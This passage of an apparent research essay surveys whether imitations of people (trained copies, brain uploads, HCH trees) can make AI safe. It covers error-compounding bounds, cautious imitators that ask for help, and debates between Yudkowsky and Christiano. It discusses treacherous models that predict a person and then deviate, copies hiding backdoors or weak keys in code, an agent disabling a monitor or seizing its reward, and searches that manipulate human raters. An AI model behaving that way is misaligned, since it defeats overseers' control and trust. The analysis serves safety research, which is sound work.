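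Wyeth would train this model from scratch, because a failed copy built from a large language model could already be much cleverer than the person. Developers would also have to control the person's surroundings carefully. If a colleague phones with unexpected news, for example, the model must receive the news too, or it will have to learn to predict both the colleague and the person. Wyeth considers this the biggest obstacle to getting the plan right.

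Nobody has tried the plan, but neuroscientists are starting to collect large sets of human brain recordings. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a project to record about 14,000 hours of brain activity from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours per person, and to train a model on the recordings. The scanners can't pick out individual neurons, so the recordings are far too coarse for an ordinary upload. Wyeth's plan needs less detail, because the recordings only have to make the person's next action much easier to predict. It is doubtful that recordings this coarse can do that an hour in advance.

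### Can an imitator learn as people do?

A faithful copy of a person should also learn as that person would. In 2026 Steven Byrnes argued that imitation can't teach continual learning to a model whose weights stay fixed after training. Continual learning is lasting change in what a mind knows and can do as it works. Keeping better notes can't replace it, because no set of notes could turn a 15-year-old into the expert they might become after 20 years in a field.

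Byrnes imagines a program learning to play an Atari game by trial and error, with its weights changing over a million steps. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, learns to predict the program's every move. Developers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it continue the game. Byrnes expects it to reproduce skills it has seen but not to keep improving as the original program would, because it would have to reproduce the effects of millions of weight changes using only the temporary activity inside a fixed network. An ideal predictor that considered every possible program could find the original learning program and run it, but a transformer is limited to the computations its architecture can perform.

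By the same argument, a language model could imitate a man called Joe as he is today, or as he would be after a month studying a branch of mathematics that appears in its training data. But it couldn't imitate Joe spending years building a new field.

Byrnes illustrates this with a model whose training data contains no trace of linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. After training, developers put several linear algebra textbooks into its context window, the text it can read while producing an answer. Byrnes predicts that the model couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the books, or develop the subject further. Each sentence in the books explains one unfamiliar concept in terms of another. A human student can overcome this difficulty because her brain changes over weeks of study, but the model's weights don't change, so it has to make sense of the books afresh each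 time it produces a word.

One critic replied that the model can write notes to itself. Once it has worked out what a matrix is, it can write an explanation suited to its own way of reading and use it to understand the next concept. Byrnes answered that such notes are just another textbook. If a student sent her finished notes back in time to before the course, her earlier self would still need weeks to understand them.

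The disagreement is about serial depth, the number of steps that must happen one after another. A transformer passes text through a fixed number of layers, each using the results of the layers below. Results from a high layer can reach a low one only if the model writes them down as words, which it then processes from the bottom layer up. Byrnes thinks understanding eigenvectors (vectors whose direction a matrix leaves unchanged) takes more successive steps than the layers allow, whatever text the model is given. His critic thinks good notes can reduce the number of steps needed, because the lower layers could quickly turn a clear explanation into a useful representation. The critic added that training by reward could teach a model to write such notes, though inefficiently. Both positions are plausible. The experiment would help to decide between them, but Byrnes said that nobody had run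 it.

Another commenter argued that the problem lies in transformers, not in imitation. A network with a large memory that it updates at every step could, in principle, imitate a learning process. In a small demonstration, a commenter trained such a network to imitate a standard strategy for choosing among slot machines over 50 rounds, and it kept learning up to round 100. But that strategy only requires keeping a record of how often each machine has been tried and how much it has paid, which is far simpler than acquiring new concepts. Byrnes doubts that the approach would work in practice for anything like human learning.

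Critics also pointed to experiments in which transformers trained on recordings of another program's learning seemed to have learned how to learn. Byrnes replied that these models may only have learned the best strategies the other program had found. Someone who watches a friend spend an hour working out how to beat a video game opponent, then uses the same strategy to win in five minutes, hasn't become a better learner. A fair test would end the recordings while the original program was still improving, then check whether the imitator performed better than anything in them. One critic cited a graph as showing this, but later agreed they had misread it.

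Byrnes asked Wyeth about a similar case. Suppose developers train AlphaZero, a game-playing program, to a chess rating of 2500 and show a transformer every stage of its improvement. Could the transformer continue to 3500 with its weights fixed? Wyeth agreed that learning within the context window probably isn't enough. But he thinks a future imitator could do it if it could update itself as it ran and played about as many games as AlphaZero would. Imitation would then select, from a family of learning methods, the one that best matches a particular person. Byrnes accepts this in principle, if developers already have a suitable family of methods to search, but nobody has one that is known to include human learning.

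Developers could instead take a finished imitator and add another way of learning, such as training by reward. Byrnes warns that this would undermine the argument that imitators are safe. Suppose a Pac-Man player learns by imitating people who are kind to the ghosts, then keeps learning from its score. It would soon stop being kind to the ghosts, losing the values that made those people worth copying.

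Byrnes's argument also applies to the HCH tree as a whole, even though each copy does only a short task and passes its results on in writing. If the copies developed a new field of mathematics, each fresh copy would have to understand it from notes. Distillation might add a new concept to the next model, because it changes the weights. Byrnes doubts that a closed group of language models can improve itself like this, but he declined to argue the point and said time would tell.

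### The mathematics results of late 2026

AI has since produced mathematics that seems at first to refute Byrnes. In November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, was proved with AI. The same month, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier (2026) reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. This means that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations. Decades of human work had lowered the exponent only to about 2.37. In early December, Google DeepMind published a computer-checked proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory. A team of AI agents did the work with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of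 the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026).

These results rule out the broad claim that AI can only repeat known mathematics. They also weaken Byrnes's supporting observation that language models fall back on familiar concepts when the work becomes innovative enough. But they don't test his main claim, which concerns models trained only to imitate. The leading language models also learn from rewards, and in mathematics a proof checker can supply those rewards without human examples. AlphaZero surpassed human players by learning from a similar kind of reward.

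The systems were also trained on existing mathematics. The matrix result, for example, is a discovery in linear algebra, which the system had already learned. To test Byrnes's claim, developers would need to train a model purely by prediction on data that excludes a field, then see whether the model could master and extend that field with its weights fixed.

The results suggest that AI can get further without human-like continual learning than one might expect from Byrnes's examples. His critic had made a similar point about AI research, where the basic concepts are already well developed and many useful discoveries need no new ones. A trained copy could therefore be very useful even if Byrnes is right, though it wouldn't faithfully copy how a person develops over years.

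### How close uploads are

To make an upload, researchers need a detailed scan of a brain and a working account of how its neurons behave and change. They have made the most progress with small animals. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) announced a full wiring map, or connectome, of a male fruit fly's central nervous system. The map covers 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest detailed map of human brain tissue covers about one cubic millimetre, and that researchers had fully checked only 104 neurons among the roughly 16,000 cells identified in it.

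Mapping a brain's wiring isn't enough to emulate it. Scientists have had a worm's complete connectome for nearly forty years and still can't emulate the worm faithfully. A researcher at MIT's McGovern Institute concludes that a simulation also needs the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal's neural activity as it behaves. As of 2025, nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-neuron detail.

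In March 2026 the company Eon Systems said it had "uploaded" a fly. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the team connected an existing model of about 140,000 fly neurons to an existing simulated body. The virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and eats. But the brain model sends the body only a few simple commands, and separate controllers trained to imitate real flies turn these into leg movements. The team chose many of the links between brain and body by hand, and the system largely lacks learning.

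Brunton's team had started work on the digital sphinx a few months earlier, but posted the preprint in response to this announcement. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says a random network connected to the same body might also produce a walking fly. Eon's Philip Shiu agrees that the model is "not a full blown copy of a fly". The model is partly an upload and partly a trained copy, so judging it by its walking may test the trained part instead of the upload.

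Most brain models also leave out plasticity, the changes in connections between neurons that allow a brain to learn. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a set of rough estimates prepared with the help of an AI model, says an upload without plasticity might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but couldn't form new memories. For now, uploads have the same weakness that Byrnes finds in trained copies. Even an upload that could learn might use slightly wrong learning rules. The expected effect is similar to that of long-term drug use. The person would still be recognisable, but their learning, emotions and personality would change.

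The same estimates put the cost of scanning one human brain at around $100 billion with current electron microscopes. A newer method that swells the tissue before imaging might reduce this to about $4 billion, but would still need around 16,000 microscopes running for a year. The scan destroys the brain, so researchers couldn't rescan it if they had missed something important. Each upload would then need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips to run at human speed. At 20,000 chips each, the world's forecast stock of AI chips at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 uploads if the chips were used for nothing else. Those uploads would take roughly 1,500 years to do the 1.1 billion person-days of work in the ten-level HCH tree.

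The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that human brain emulation is a few decades away. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) says the main barrier is a shortage of good experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms. Very capable AI could speed up the analysis, but *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that the first human upload would still take at least about a year, because researchers would have to build equipment, treat tissue and test the method on mice. On these estimates, uploads will probably arrive too late to supervise the first AI systems smarter than people.

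### The two kinds of copy compared

Some people already make rough copies of a person by giving a language model a very long file about that person's life, a method they call sideloading. Wyeth doubts that prompting or fine-tuning a language model will produce a copy that behaves like the person in unfamiliar situations. The table therefore lists sideloads as trained copies.

| | Trained copy | Upload |
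|---|---|---|
| What is copied | What a person says and does | The brain structure and processes that produce behaviour |
| Data needed | Many recorded answers or actions, plus brain recordings in Wyeth's plan | A scan of nearly every neuron and connection, chemical detail, and rules for how neurons respond and change |
| Behaviour in new situations | Uncertain, because many processes fit the same recordings | Like the person's, if the scan and the rules include everything that matters |
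| Ability to learn | Mostly through text in its context window while its weights stay fixed | The person's own in principle, but largely missing from current models |
| Whose values | The demonstrator's or a blend of many people's, with possible traces of earlier training | One person's at the time of the scan |
| Main failures | Invented details, inconsistent blends, inner optimisers | Missing biology, altered personality, drift, mistreatment |
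| Cost and readiness | Rough copies exist and are cheap to run | About $4 billion to $100 billion for a first scan, thousands of chips to run, probably decades away |

An ideal upload would be better than a trained copy in almost every way except cost. But laboratories today can only choose between a rough trained copy and no copy.

### Objections to uploads

An upload begins as the same person as its original, but Wyeth accepts that the two would tend to drift apart as their experiences differed, and that strong sufficiency would probably weaken into weak sufficiency. One commenter expected a much faster copy to change especially quickly, partly because conversations with ordinary people would bore it. Wyeth replied that people usually approve of how their values have changed, and that he feels protective towards his younger self. The commenter answered that people naturally approve of their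 current values, and that the real test is whether the younger self would have agreed. Operators could prevent drift by restarting the upload from its original scan every day, but this would erase everything it had learned.

People could also abuse uploads. Another commenter feared that owners would run them on private servers and secretly do whatever they liked to them. Democracies are stable partly because citizens can rise up against their governments, and uploads on a server couldn't do that. Wyeth thought this outcome plausible but far from certain, and expected people to put enormous effort into planning once uploading became practical. He hopes to be among the early uploads and to help shape the rules, though whoever controls the technology would have to let him.

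A perfect copy of a cruel person would be just as cruel and potentially much more powerful. Wyeth proposes uploading more than ten people at first, and eventually perhaps everyone, so that the others could band together against anyone dangerous. He would choose the first groups carefully for philosophical ability. Dai objected that such a group wouldn't represent humanity (philosophers are more often atheists, for example) and that power might corrupt its members, and asked why the first uploads would go on to upload everyone else. Wyeth said he would probably upload many people he trusts next and wouldn't try to rule alone, but he couldn't guarantee being among the first.

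His answer depends on the uploads staying roughly equal in power. If one gets far more computing power than the rest, the others may be unable to stop it. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that an upload would be an aligned or mostly aligned AI, but warns that the uploaded person would be extremely powerful and cut off from humanity.

Uploads would also face competition from minds without human limits. One commenter imagined a company that uses only human uploads competing with one that designs minds able to hold a million items in working memory, compared with about seven for a person. Wyeth suggested that governments could ban reckless designs, or that uploads could learn to improve themselves without losing their values. He admits that uploads will probably be less efficient than other AI, and that his plan looks much easier if developers pause the more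 dangerous kinds. This is a serious weakness, because a world able to enforce such a pause would already have removed much of the danger that uploads are meant to address.

HCH also raises a moral problem, because an upload that reproduces a person's brain processes closely enough may be conscious and able to suffer. Running the ten-level tree with uploads could then mean creating about 1.1 billion people to answer one question and deleting each within a day. Wyeth thinks uploads need a comfortable virtual environment and secure hardware, and says good government could prevent mass suffering among them. He concedes that humanity's record is poor, since it runs factory farms despite having laws against animal cruelty. Using uploads as disposable workers would also break the conditions under which he expects them to stay loyal. Trained copies may have moral standing too, but the case is less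 clear because they need not share the brain processes that make people conscious.

### Defining a goal through an emulated person

Two earlier proposals use an emulated person to define an AI's goal, without requiring anyone to build or run the emulation. Christiano described the first, indirect normativity, in 2012. It defines a mathematical model of one person by favouring simple programs that fit a large record of their brain and behaviour. In an imaginary setting, the modelled person has an enormously powerful computer, ample time to think, and copies of themselves to work with. They eventually write down a utility function, a rule for scoring possible outcomes, and the AI's goal is to maximise that score.

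No real computer could run this process, so the AI would have to reason about how the process would end. It might conclude quite early that the person wouldn't choose a rule that favours human extinction, while still unsure about most of the details.

Tamsin Leake later proposed QACI, short for "question-answer counterfactual interval". A person receives a file of random data, thinks for a fixed period, such as a week, and saves a reply. The AI's goal depends on what the person would have replied if the file had contained a real question. A reply can include a question for another period, so QACI can link many short periods into one long deliberation, much as HCH links many copies.

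Both proposals are meant to capture what a person would conclude after far more thought than anyone has time for, and neither requires a brain scanner that can copy every neuron. But both identify the person in the data by favoring simple explanations. This makes Christiano's argument about simulated beings who plant errors more relevant here than to an ordinary neural network, because the explanation with the most weight might not describe the person. Also, nobody yet knows how to make a powerful AI pursue a goal written as a mathematical definition.

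## How inexact can a copy be before the safety argument fails?

Uploads are probably decades away, so any copy that a laboratory makes soon will be a trained model that gets some things wrong. Both sides accept that an exact copy of a person would be as safe as that person, but they disagree about how much of this safety a rough copy would keep. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky argues that the answer depends on the kind of error, because some errors are more dangerous than others even when the copies are equally inaccurate.

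### Three rough copies of a programmer

Yudkowsky thinks a copy that behaved exactly like Christiano with an IQ five points lower would be fairly safe. If someone asked it for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube, it might write a slower one than Christiano would, but it would have no more reason than he does to hide phone signals in it. This holds only if the five IQ points are the only difference and the developers know that for sure.

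A copy might instead be close to the person in its raw output, writing programs that match his in all but a few characters. A random error usually just breaks a program. But changing one well-chosen character can reverse the test that decides who may log in, and a 10,000-character program with that change still matches the original in 99.99% of its characters. Yudkowsky expects such closeness to offer very little protection if something clever is choosing the errors.

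A copy that passes a Turing test can still have faults that the judges wouldn't notice. For example, it could produce a deliberately weak encryption key if they can't recognise one. Yudkowsky thinks this kind of copy would offer no protection against hidden side effects.

The safety argument needs a copy that differs from the person only in being less intelligent. Laboratories can't establish this by measuring how well a model predicts the person's words or by having judges assess the copy. Christiano relies on oversight and worst-case testing, rather than accurate imitation, to keep a less intelligent copy aligned. Wyeth is more hopeful about imitation itself, and argues in *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* that a carefully built imitator's capabilities won't extend further than its alignment, so developers can learn from its failures. He accepts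 that the copy must stay faithful in new circumstances and over long periods, and that this is hard to achieve.

### Copies of copies

Yudkowsky uses D for the amount of error a scheme allows, and calls a copy with that much error a D-imitation. The training loop also needs DD-imitations, which are imperfect copies of a group of imperfect copies. He would take a practical interest in the scheme only if both kinds reliably kept the original person's good character and several other conditions were met.

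In the loop, model A₁ learns from a person who consults A₀, so some of A₀'s mistakes end up in the answers that A₁ learns to give. Training scores A₁ on how well it matches those flawed answers, so it repeats the old mistakes even when it scores perfectly, and a lower score usually means it has added new ones. If each round turns 1% of the remaining good answers bad and nobody repairs any, about 9.6% of the answers (1 − 0.99¹⁰) are bad after ten rounds, and about 63% are bad after a hundred.

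But the person takes part in every round and can repair mistakes. If they fix half of the inherited errors each time, the share of bad answers levels off at about 2%. So the number of rounds matters less than whether the person can recognise the errors. A less capable copy's mistakes are often easy to spot, but the person will probably miss errors that fooled the judges in the previous round. In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, a second model imitated the human to generate most of the training data. In that setup, the repairs also depend on an imperfect copy.

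These figures assume that each answer depends on only one earlier answer. When an answer depends on many others, errors can spread through the tree much faster.

### How small mistakes add up

Mistakes also accumulate within a single task. A car trained to imitate recordings of a careful driver may drift slightly towards the kerb. The driver never went that close, so the recordings don't show how to steer back, and the car's next mistake is likely to be worse.

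Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bounds. Let a task have T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let e be the rate at which the imitator departs from the demonstrator's choices, measured in the situations that the demonstrator encounters. For plain behavioural cloning, which trains only on recordings,

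extra cost ≤ T²e.

The chance of making a mistake somewhere is at most about Te, and one mistake can spoil up to T steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps is at most about T²e. With T = 1,000 and e = 0.001, this bound is 1,000, which is every step, so it gives no information. Still, an imitator that never recovered from its first mistake would spend about 368 of the 1,000 steps off course on average.

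Ross and colleagues propose a method called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". Developers run the imitator, record the situations it gets into, and ask the demonstrator what they would have done there. They add the answers to the training data, retrain the imitator and repeat. The recordings now show how to steer away from the kerb. If e is the error rate in the situations the imitators themselves encounter, then with enough data and rounds of training,

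extra cost ≤ uTe + a constant.

Here u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 1, the main term is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. But if one mistake can send the car over a cliff, u may be close to 1,000, and the corrections aren't guaranteed to improve the result.

The HCH training loop already includes some of this correction, because the person works with the current model's real answers, mistakes included. It doesn't automatically cover mistakes a copy makes partway through its own answer. To cover those, developers would have to show the person the unfinished answer and ask them to continue it.

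### When the quadratic growth disappears

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that recordings alone can sometimes do much better than T²e suggests. Their method trains with the log loss, the same standard that language models use, which penalises a model according to how little probability it gave to the demonstrator's actual choice. They assume that the demonstrator always makes the same choice in the same situation, and that the set of policies the learner considers includes the demonstrator's. For a finite set of M policies and n complete recordings, the loss of reward is at most

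8R ln(2M/δ) / n,

where R is the most reward a run can earn and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With a million policies, 10,000 recordings, δ = 1% and R = 1,000, the imitator loses at most about 15 of the 1,000 points.

The number of steps doesn't appear separately in this formula. The imitator and the demonstrator encounter the same situations until they first disagree, so the chance of any disagreement during a run is the same whichever of them is acting. Log loss lets developers control that chance for the whole run, instead of starting from an average error per step. The result is most useful when the imitator applies one set of learned parameters at every step, as a language model does. If it learned a separate policy for each step, M would grow so fast that the quadratic dependence could return. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not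 make the imitators worse.

People don't fit these assumptions well, because the same person may answer a question differently on different days. Foster and colleagues prove that when demonstrators choose partly at random, the number of recordings needed can grow with the square of the task's length. In the worst case, even live corrections don't help.

A neural network is also unlikely to contain an exact model of any person. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies how many times worse the trained model is than the best available one when no available model matches the demonstrator. For any training objective in the style of next-token prediction, this ratio must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text in the worst case. Other methods could avoid this growth in principle.

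Demonstrators also make mistakes. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) tests this on a task where a small model adds 31 numbers step by step and reports the remainder after division by 7. When the expert was almost always right, learning from recordings of its work was fastest. The experimenters then gave the expert a 20% chance of making a mistake at each step, after which all its later steps were wrong too. Such an expert completes all 31 steps correctly only about once in a thousand tries. Ordinary log-loss training learned nothing from it, even after more than a million interactions. Two new methods that account for the expert's noise and use its advice on the learner's own attempts reached perfect accuracy. The noise is much harsher than a competent person's, but the result is a good reason to collect human corrections to the model's attempts as well as finished human answers.

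The size of each correction may matter too. *Projected Distillation* (2026) analyses training in which a corrector edits a model's own attempts. The guaranteed limit on the loss grows in proportion to the answer's length when the edits are as small as possible, and with the square of the length when the corrector rewrites the attempt completely. The guarantee assumes that each word is rewarded separately, which is often untrue, since one wrong line can make a whole proof worthless.

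The guarantee from Foster and colleagues suits text and other choices from a fixed list better than continuous movements, even though their walking robot did well. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that in some systems with continuous movements, an imitator with a simple, smooth policy must accumulate errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, even though the system settles down by itself after a disturbance. More varied demonstrations and policies that plan several movements at once can help. HCH avoids this problem as long as its copies only read and write.

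### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

The bounds for behavioural cloning and DAgger limit the loss from each step and assume that training can restart after a disaster. A laboratory can reset a simulated car after a crash, but it can't undo damage to a client relationship or a country. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, prove a result for a world that never resets.

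The imitator starts with a weighted list of candidate models of the person. Whenever the person acts, it raises the weight of the models that predicted the action well. It then goes through the models from heaviest to lightest and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the total so far. If α is 1% and the weights are 60%, 30%, 9.99% and 0.01%, it keeps the first three. A smaller α makes it consider more models and act more cautiously.

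The imitator takes each possible action with the lowest probability any remaining model gives it. Suppose three models give action A probabilities of 50%, 40% and 30%, and action B the remaining 50%, 60% and 70%. The imitator takes A with probability 30% and B with probability 50%. The other 20% of the time, it asks the person to choose. If the models agreed completely, nothing would be left over and it would never ask.

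If the true model of the person is on the remaining list, the imitator can never choose an action by itself with a higher probability than the person would, so it never does anything the person would never do. Actions that the person might take can become slightly more common, because the person can also choose them when the imitator asks. If the chance of asking is θ, an action becomes at most 1 + θ times as likely as it would be with the person in charge. For example, suppose the person chooses evenly between A and B, and the imitator chooses B 50% of the time and asks the person 20% of the time. The person chooses B half the time when asked, which adds 10%, so B happens 60% of the time in total.

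Over a long run, these small increases can multiply, so Cohen and colleagues had to prove that the imitator asks less and less often. If the true model starts with weight w and there are A possible actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

s = A × (24/w + 12) / α³.

The chance that the true model ever drops off the list is at most α/w. Now take some dangerous event that would happen within t steps with probability p if the person did everything. The chance that it happens under the imitator while the true model stays on the list is at most

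t²s / [ln x − 3 ln(ln(1 + ∛x))]³, where x = t²s / (27p).

This bound approaches zero as p does, but extremely slowly. Suppose there are two actions and 1,000 steps, with w = 0.1 and α = 0.001. To keep the bound below 1%, p would have to be about 10 to the power of −1,600,000. The theorem is therefore much more useful for ruling out things a person would never do than things they would do very rarely.

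An imitator can do far better in practice than the bounds suggest. Cohen and colleagues simulated one that takes over from a travel agent choosing restaurants for three fussy clients. It considered 531,441 models of the agent. In each of 20 runs of 32,768 steps, about 12,000 steps called for a recommendation. The imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client left. But the problem was tiny, and the true model was included among the candidates by design.

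The theorem requires this to be true of real people as well. It also requires the world to respond to an action in the same way whoever chooses it, which could fail if clients treat a machine differently from a person. If α is well below w, as it should be, the bound on asking grows with roughly the fourth power of 1/w. The most general version considers every program that could describe the person, which nobody can compute.

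### How many questions would it ask?

Cohen presented the theorem in a 2021 post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, and Christiano questioned how many times the imitator would have to ask. Christiano described a case in which N candidate models face N decisions and disagree at every one. The imitator cannot tell in advance which model is right, so it must ask N times. The number of questions then grows in proportion to 1/w, and Christiano thought that w for a real person might be below 2^(−10¹⁴).

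Cohen agreed about the worst case but thought it unrealistic. Most wrong models would fail early. Each answer that eliminates half of the remaining weight doubles the true model's share, so thirty such answers are enough to pick one model out of a billion. Progress gets harder once the only wrong models left are inner optimisers that predict the person perfectly until deviating would help them.

Vanessa Kosoy sketched a rule for a simpler case, with two possible actions and a person who never varies. If the treacherous models have total weight ε and the true model has at least weight δ, the number of questions is roughly ln(1/ε) + ε/δ. With ε a thousand times δ, this comes to about a thousand questions, which is feasible for a laboratory. Christiano accepted the sketch but thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰ or more. The ratio would be that large if the true model took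 only 100 more bits to describe than a treacherous one. Cohen guessed that the true model would be simpler, because a treacherous one has to compute both what the person would do and when to deviate. Christiano replied that a program can be shorter than one of its parts if it generates that part as it runs.

The safety of the method depends heavily on this ratio, which nobody has measured. HCH makes the requirement stricter. Christiano suggested that in a tree of N calls, the imitator might have to limit the relative increase in risk to about 1/N. He expected the number of questions to grow at least in proportion to N, which would mean on the order of a billion questions for the ten-level tree.

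*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) instead has its agent ask a mentor whenever its situation is too far from those it has already asked about. The analysis multiplies the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, because a one-in-a-million risk, repeated a million times, leaves only a 37% chance of survival. The agent is meant to avoid catastrophe almost as well as the mentor over the whole run. But someone has to define the distance between situations, and a request that looks familiar may differ in a detail that makes it dangerous.

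### Staying close to an imperfect copy

The cautious imitator could also help with the penalty meant to keep a reward-trained model close to an imitator. Cohen and colleagues show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty can fail even when the imitator is a good copy.

The usual measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, creates a difficulty because it depends on direction. The imitator described earlier gives a probability of one in a thousand to disabling a monitor, which the trusted person would never do. The distance from the person to the imitator is only ln(1/0.999), or about 0.001, so the imitator is an excellent copy by the standard used in training. An agent that behaves exactly like the imitator is at distance zero from it, but the distance from that agent to the person is infinite, because the agent sometimes disables the monitor and the person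 never would.

The agent can depart further from human behaviour in new situations. Any explanation of the person's behaviour can be altered by adding a rule that, after some event that has never happened before, the person will do whatever earns the most reward. Both versions make the same predictions until the event, so earlier recordings can't distinguish them. If the rule takes 20 extra bits to describe, an ideal Bayesian imitator gives the altered version about a millionth of the original's weight. An agent that waits for the event and then pursues reward without restraint incurs a total penalty of about ln(2²⁰), or 14, however long it continues.

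More training data barely helps, because even if it includes some of the simple events that had never happened before, the agent can wait for slightly more complicated ones. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering road conditions missing from enormous datasets.

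Their experiment tests part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. Mixtral played a student in a chat, and an agent playing the teacher earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. An unmodified Mixtral also served as the imitator that the teacher had to stay close to. The experimenters capped the teacher's total distance from the imitator over the whole chat at either 10 or 20 nats, a unit based on natural logarithms.

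With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, so mutual silence was a safe way to collect reward. Most of the divergence from Mixtral came at the start, because once a chat consists of blank lines, Mixtral predicts more of them. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher did this only part of the time. Even that limit allows behaviour that the imitator would produce about once in 22,000 chats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly say nothing to a student who had just written "I didn't want to bother you."

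GPT-3.5 compared the transcripts and preferred the original Mixtral to the 20-nat teacher 88.7% of the time, and to the 10-nat teacher 84.7% of the time. Making the chats longer without raising the budget didn't make the silences rarer. These results are good evidence that behaviour can change a lot even when the average distance per word is small. They are weaker evidence for the full theorem, because the agent was far too limited to wait for an unusual event and then seize control of its reward.

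As a remedy, the paper replaces the ordinary imitator with the cautious one from 2022. If the true model of the person stays on the imitator's list, the imitator's probability for any action is never higher than the person's. An agent within a given distance of this imitator is therefore at least as close to the person, and any action the person would never take carries an infinite penalty. The agent can still find better plans than the person would, as long as each step is something the person might do. When no action would keep the agent within the allowed distance, it has to stop and ask for help.

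This fixes the penalty but leaves the computing problem unsolved. An approximation that needs less computation is to train several imitators and defer to the person when the imitators disagree. Menda and colleagues tried a version of this in 2019, in tasks that could restart after a failure, and found that it made their imitator more robust. Cohen and colleagues think it may be a step in the right direction, but where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse it without a strong argument that the imitators cover all the explanations that matter. Networks that learn from the same recordings may all agree and still be wrong about what the person would do.

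## Does a group of well-meaning copies behave well as a whole?

Even if every copy in the tree behaved exactly as a decent, sensible person would, the tree could still give harmful answers, because its output depends on how thousands or millions of small contributions combine. Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that good members don't guarantee a good group, but they disagree about whether designers can rule out the harmful combinations.

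### People who run a program they don't understand

Yudkowsky's objection in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle. A man who knows only English sits in a room and follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols. With enough rules and paper, the room produces fluent Chinese replies. Searle concluded that nothing in the room understands Chinese. Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole can understand it even though the man doesn't. If the conversation is about ordering dinner, the man's taste in food doesn't affect the order.

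When Yudkowsky asked what a large tree of copies would look like, Christiano described people who live for a single day and pass around one another's phone numbers, with nobody understanding the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". He argued that people can apply their good intentions only to things they understand, so if the group understands something that no member does, it isn't obvious how the members' good intentions would influence what the group does with it.

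In the extreme case, each person acts as a transistor, one of the tiny switches in a computer chip. Some people receive two notes and write 1 only if both are 1. Others write 1 only if the first is 0 and the second is 1. Enough people following these two rules could run any program a chip can run, including one that plans a bank fraud. Each person would have answered a trivial question honestly, and someone who would refuse to help with fraud couldn't tell when to refuse. Hubinger's instruction not to carry out arbitrary programs doesn't help either, because a person who sees only two notes can't tell that they are helping to run a program.

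Yudkowsky objects to dividing work this finely. He believes a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano could do nice things. But the scheme depends on short tasks, which are the only kind a laboratory can record in bulk.

Christiano's reply rests on his view that misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures, which designers can avoid. In the transistor case, the danger comes from the program, which someone had to write or search for. Decent people who divide up their own work have no reason to write a program for fraud. This is a good answer to the idea that a group behaves badly simply because it is large and fragmented.

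The argument that well-meaning copies behave well as a group is less convincing if harmful optimisation can start by accident, as it does in an example from Christiano. One person asks a copy what the user wants and gets back a description of the user's values. They then ask another copy which action is best according to those values. Both questions sound innocent, but the second copy is now optimising for a description that is probably incomplete. If the description says that the user wants a project finished but omits their wish to stay in charge, the best action according to the description may be to stop the user from interfering.

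Christiano concludes that the people in the tree need more than common sense. They also have to know which kinds of optimisation cause trouble, and he expects this to require progress in theory. He thinks an existing person might manage if they were paranoid enough, but he doesn't rely on it. His reply doesn't show that designers can meet this requirement.

### Searching for whatever pleases the reader

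A tree can also start optimising for the approval of its own members. Suppose someone needs a clear explanation of a difficult point. They ask ten copies for drafts, have other copies rate them, ask for ten new versions of the winner, and repeat the process. This is a simple genetic algorithm. If the improvements build on one another, six rounds of picking the best of ten can apply about as much selection as picking the best of a million.

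If the raters respond to confidence and flattery as well as to accuracy, the search will increase all three. Yudkowsky expects a system much smarter than its members to find text that manipulates them, because people "are not secure systems". Telling each copy to keep its searches short may not prevent this, since each copy in this example already compares only ten drafts. Designers would have to limit the whole tree's search, which is harder for any one person in the tree to notice.

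### Messages that spread

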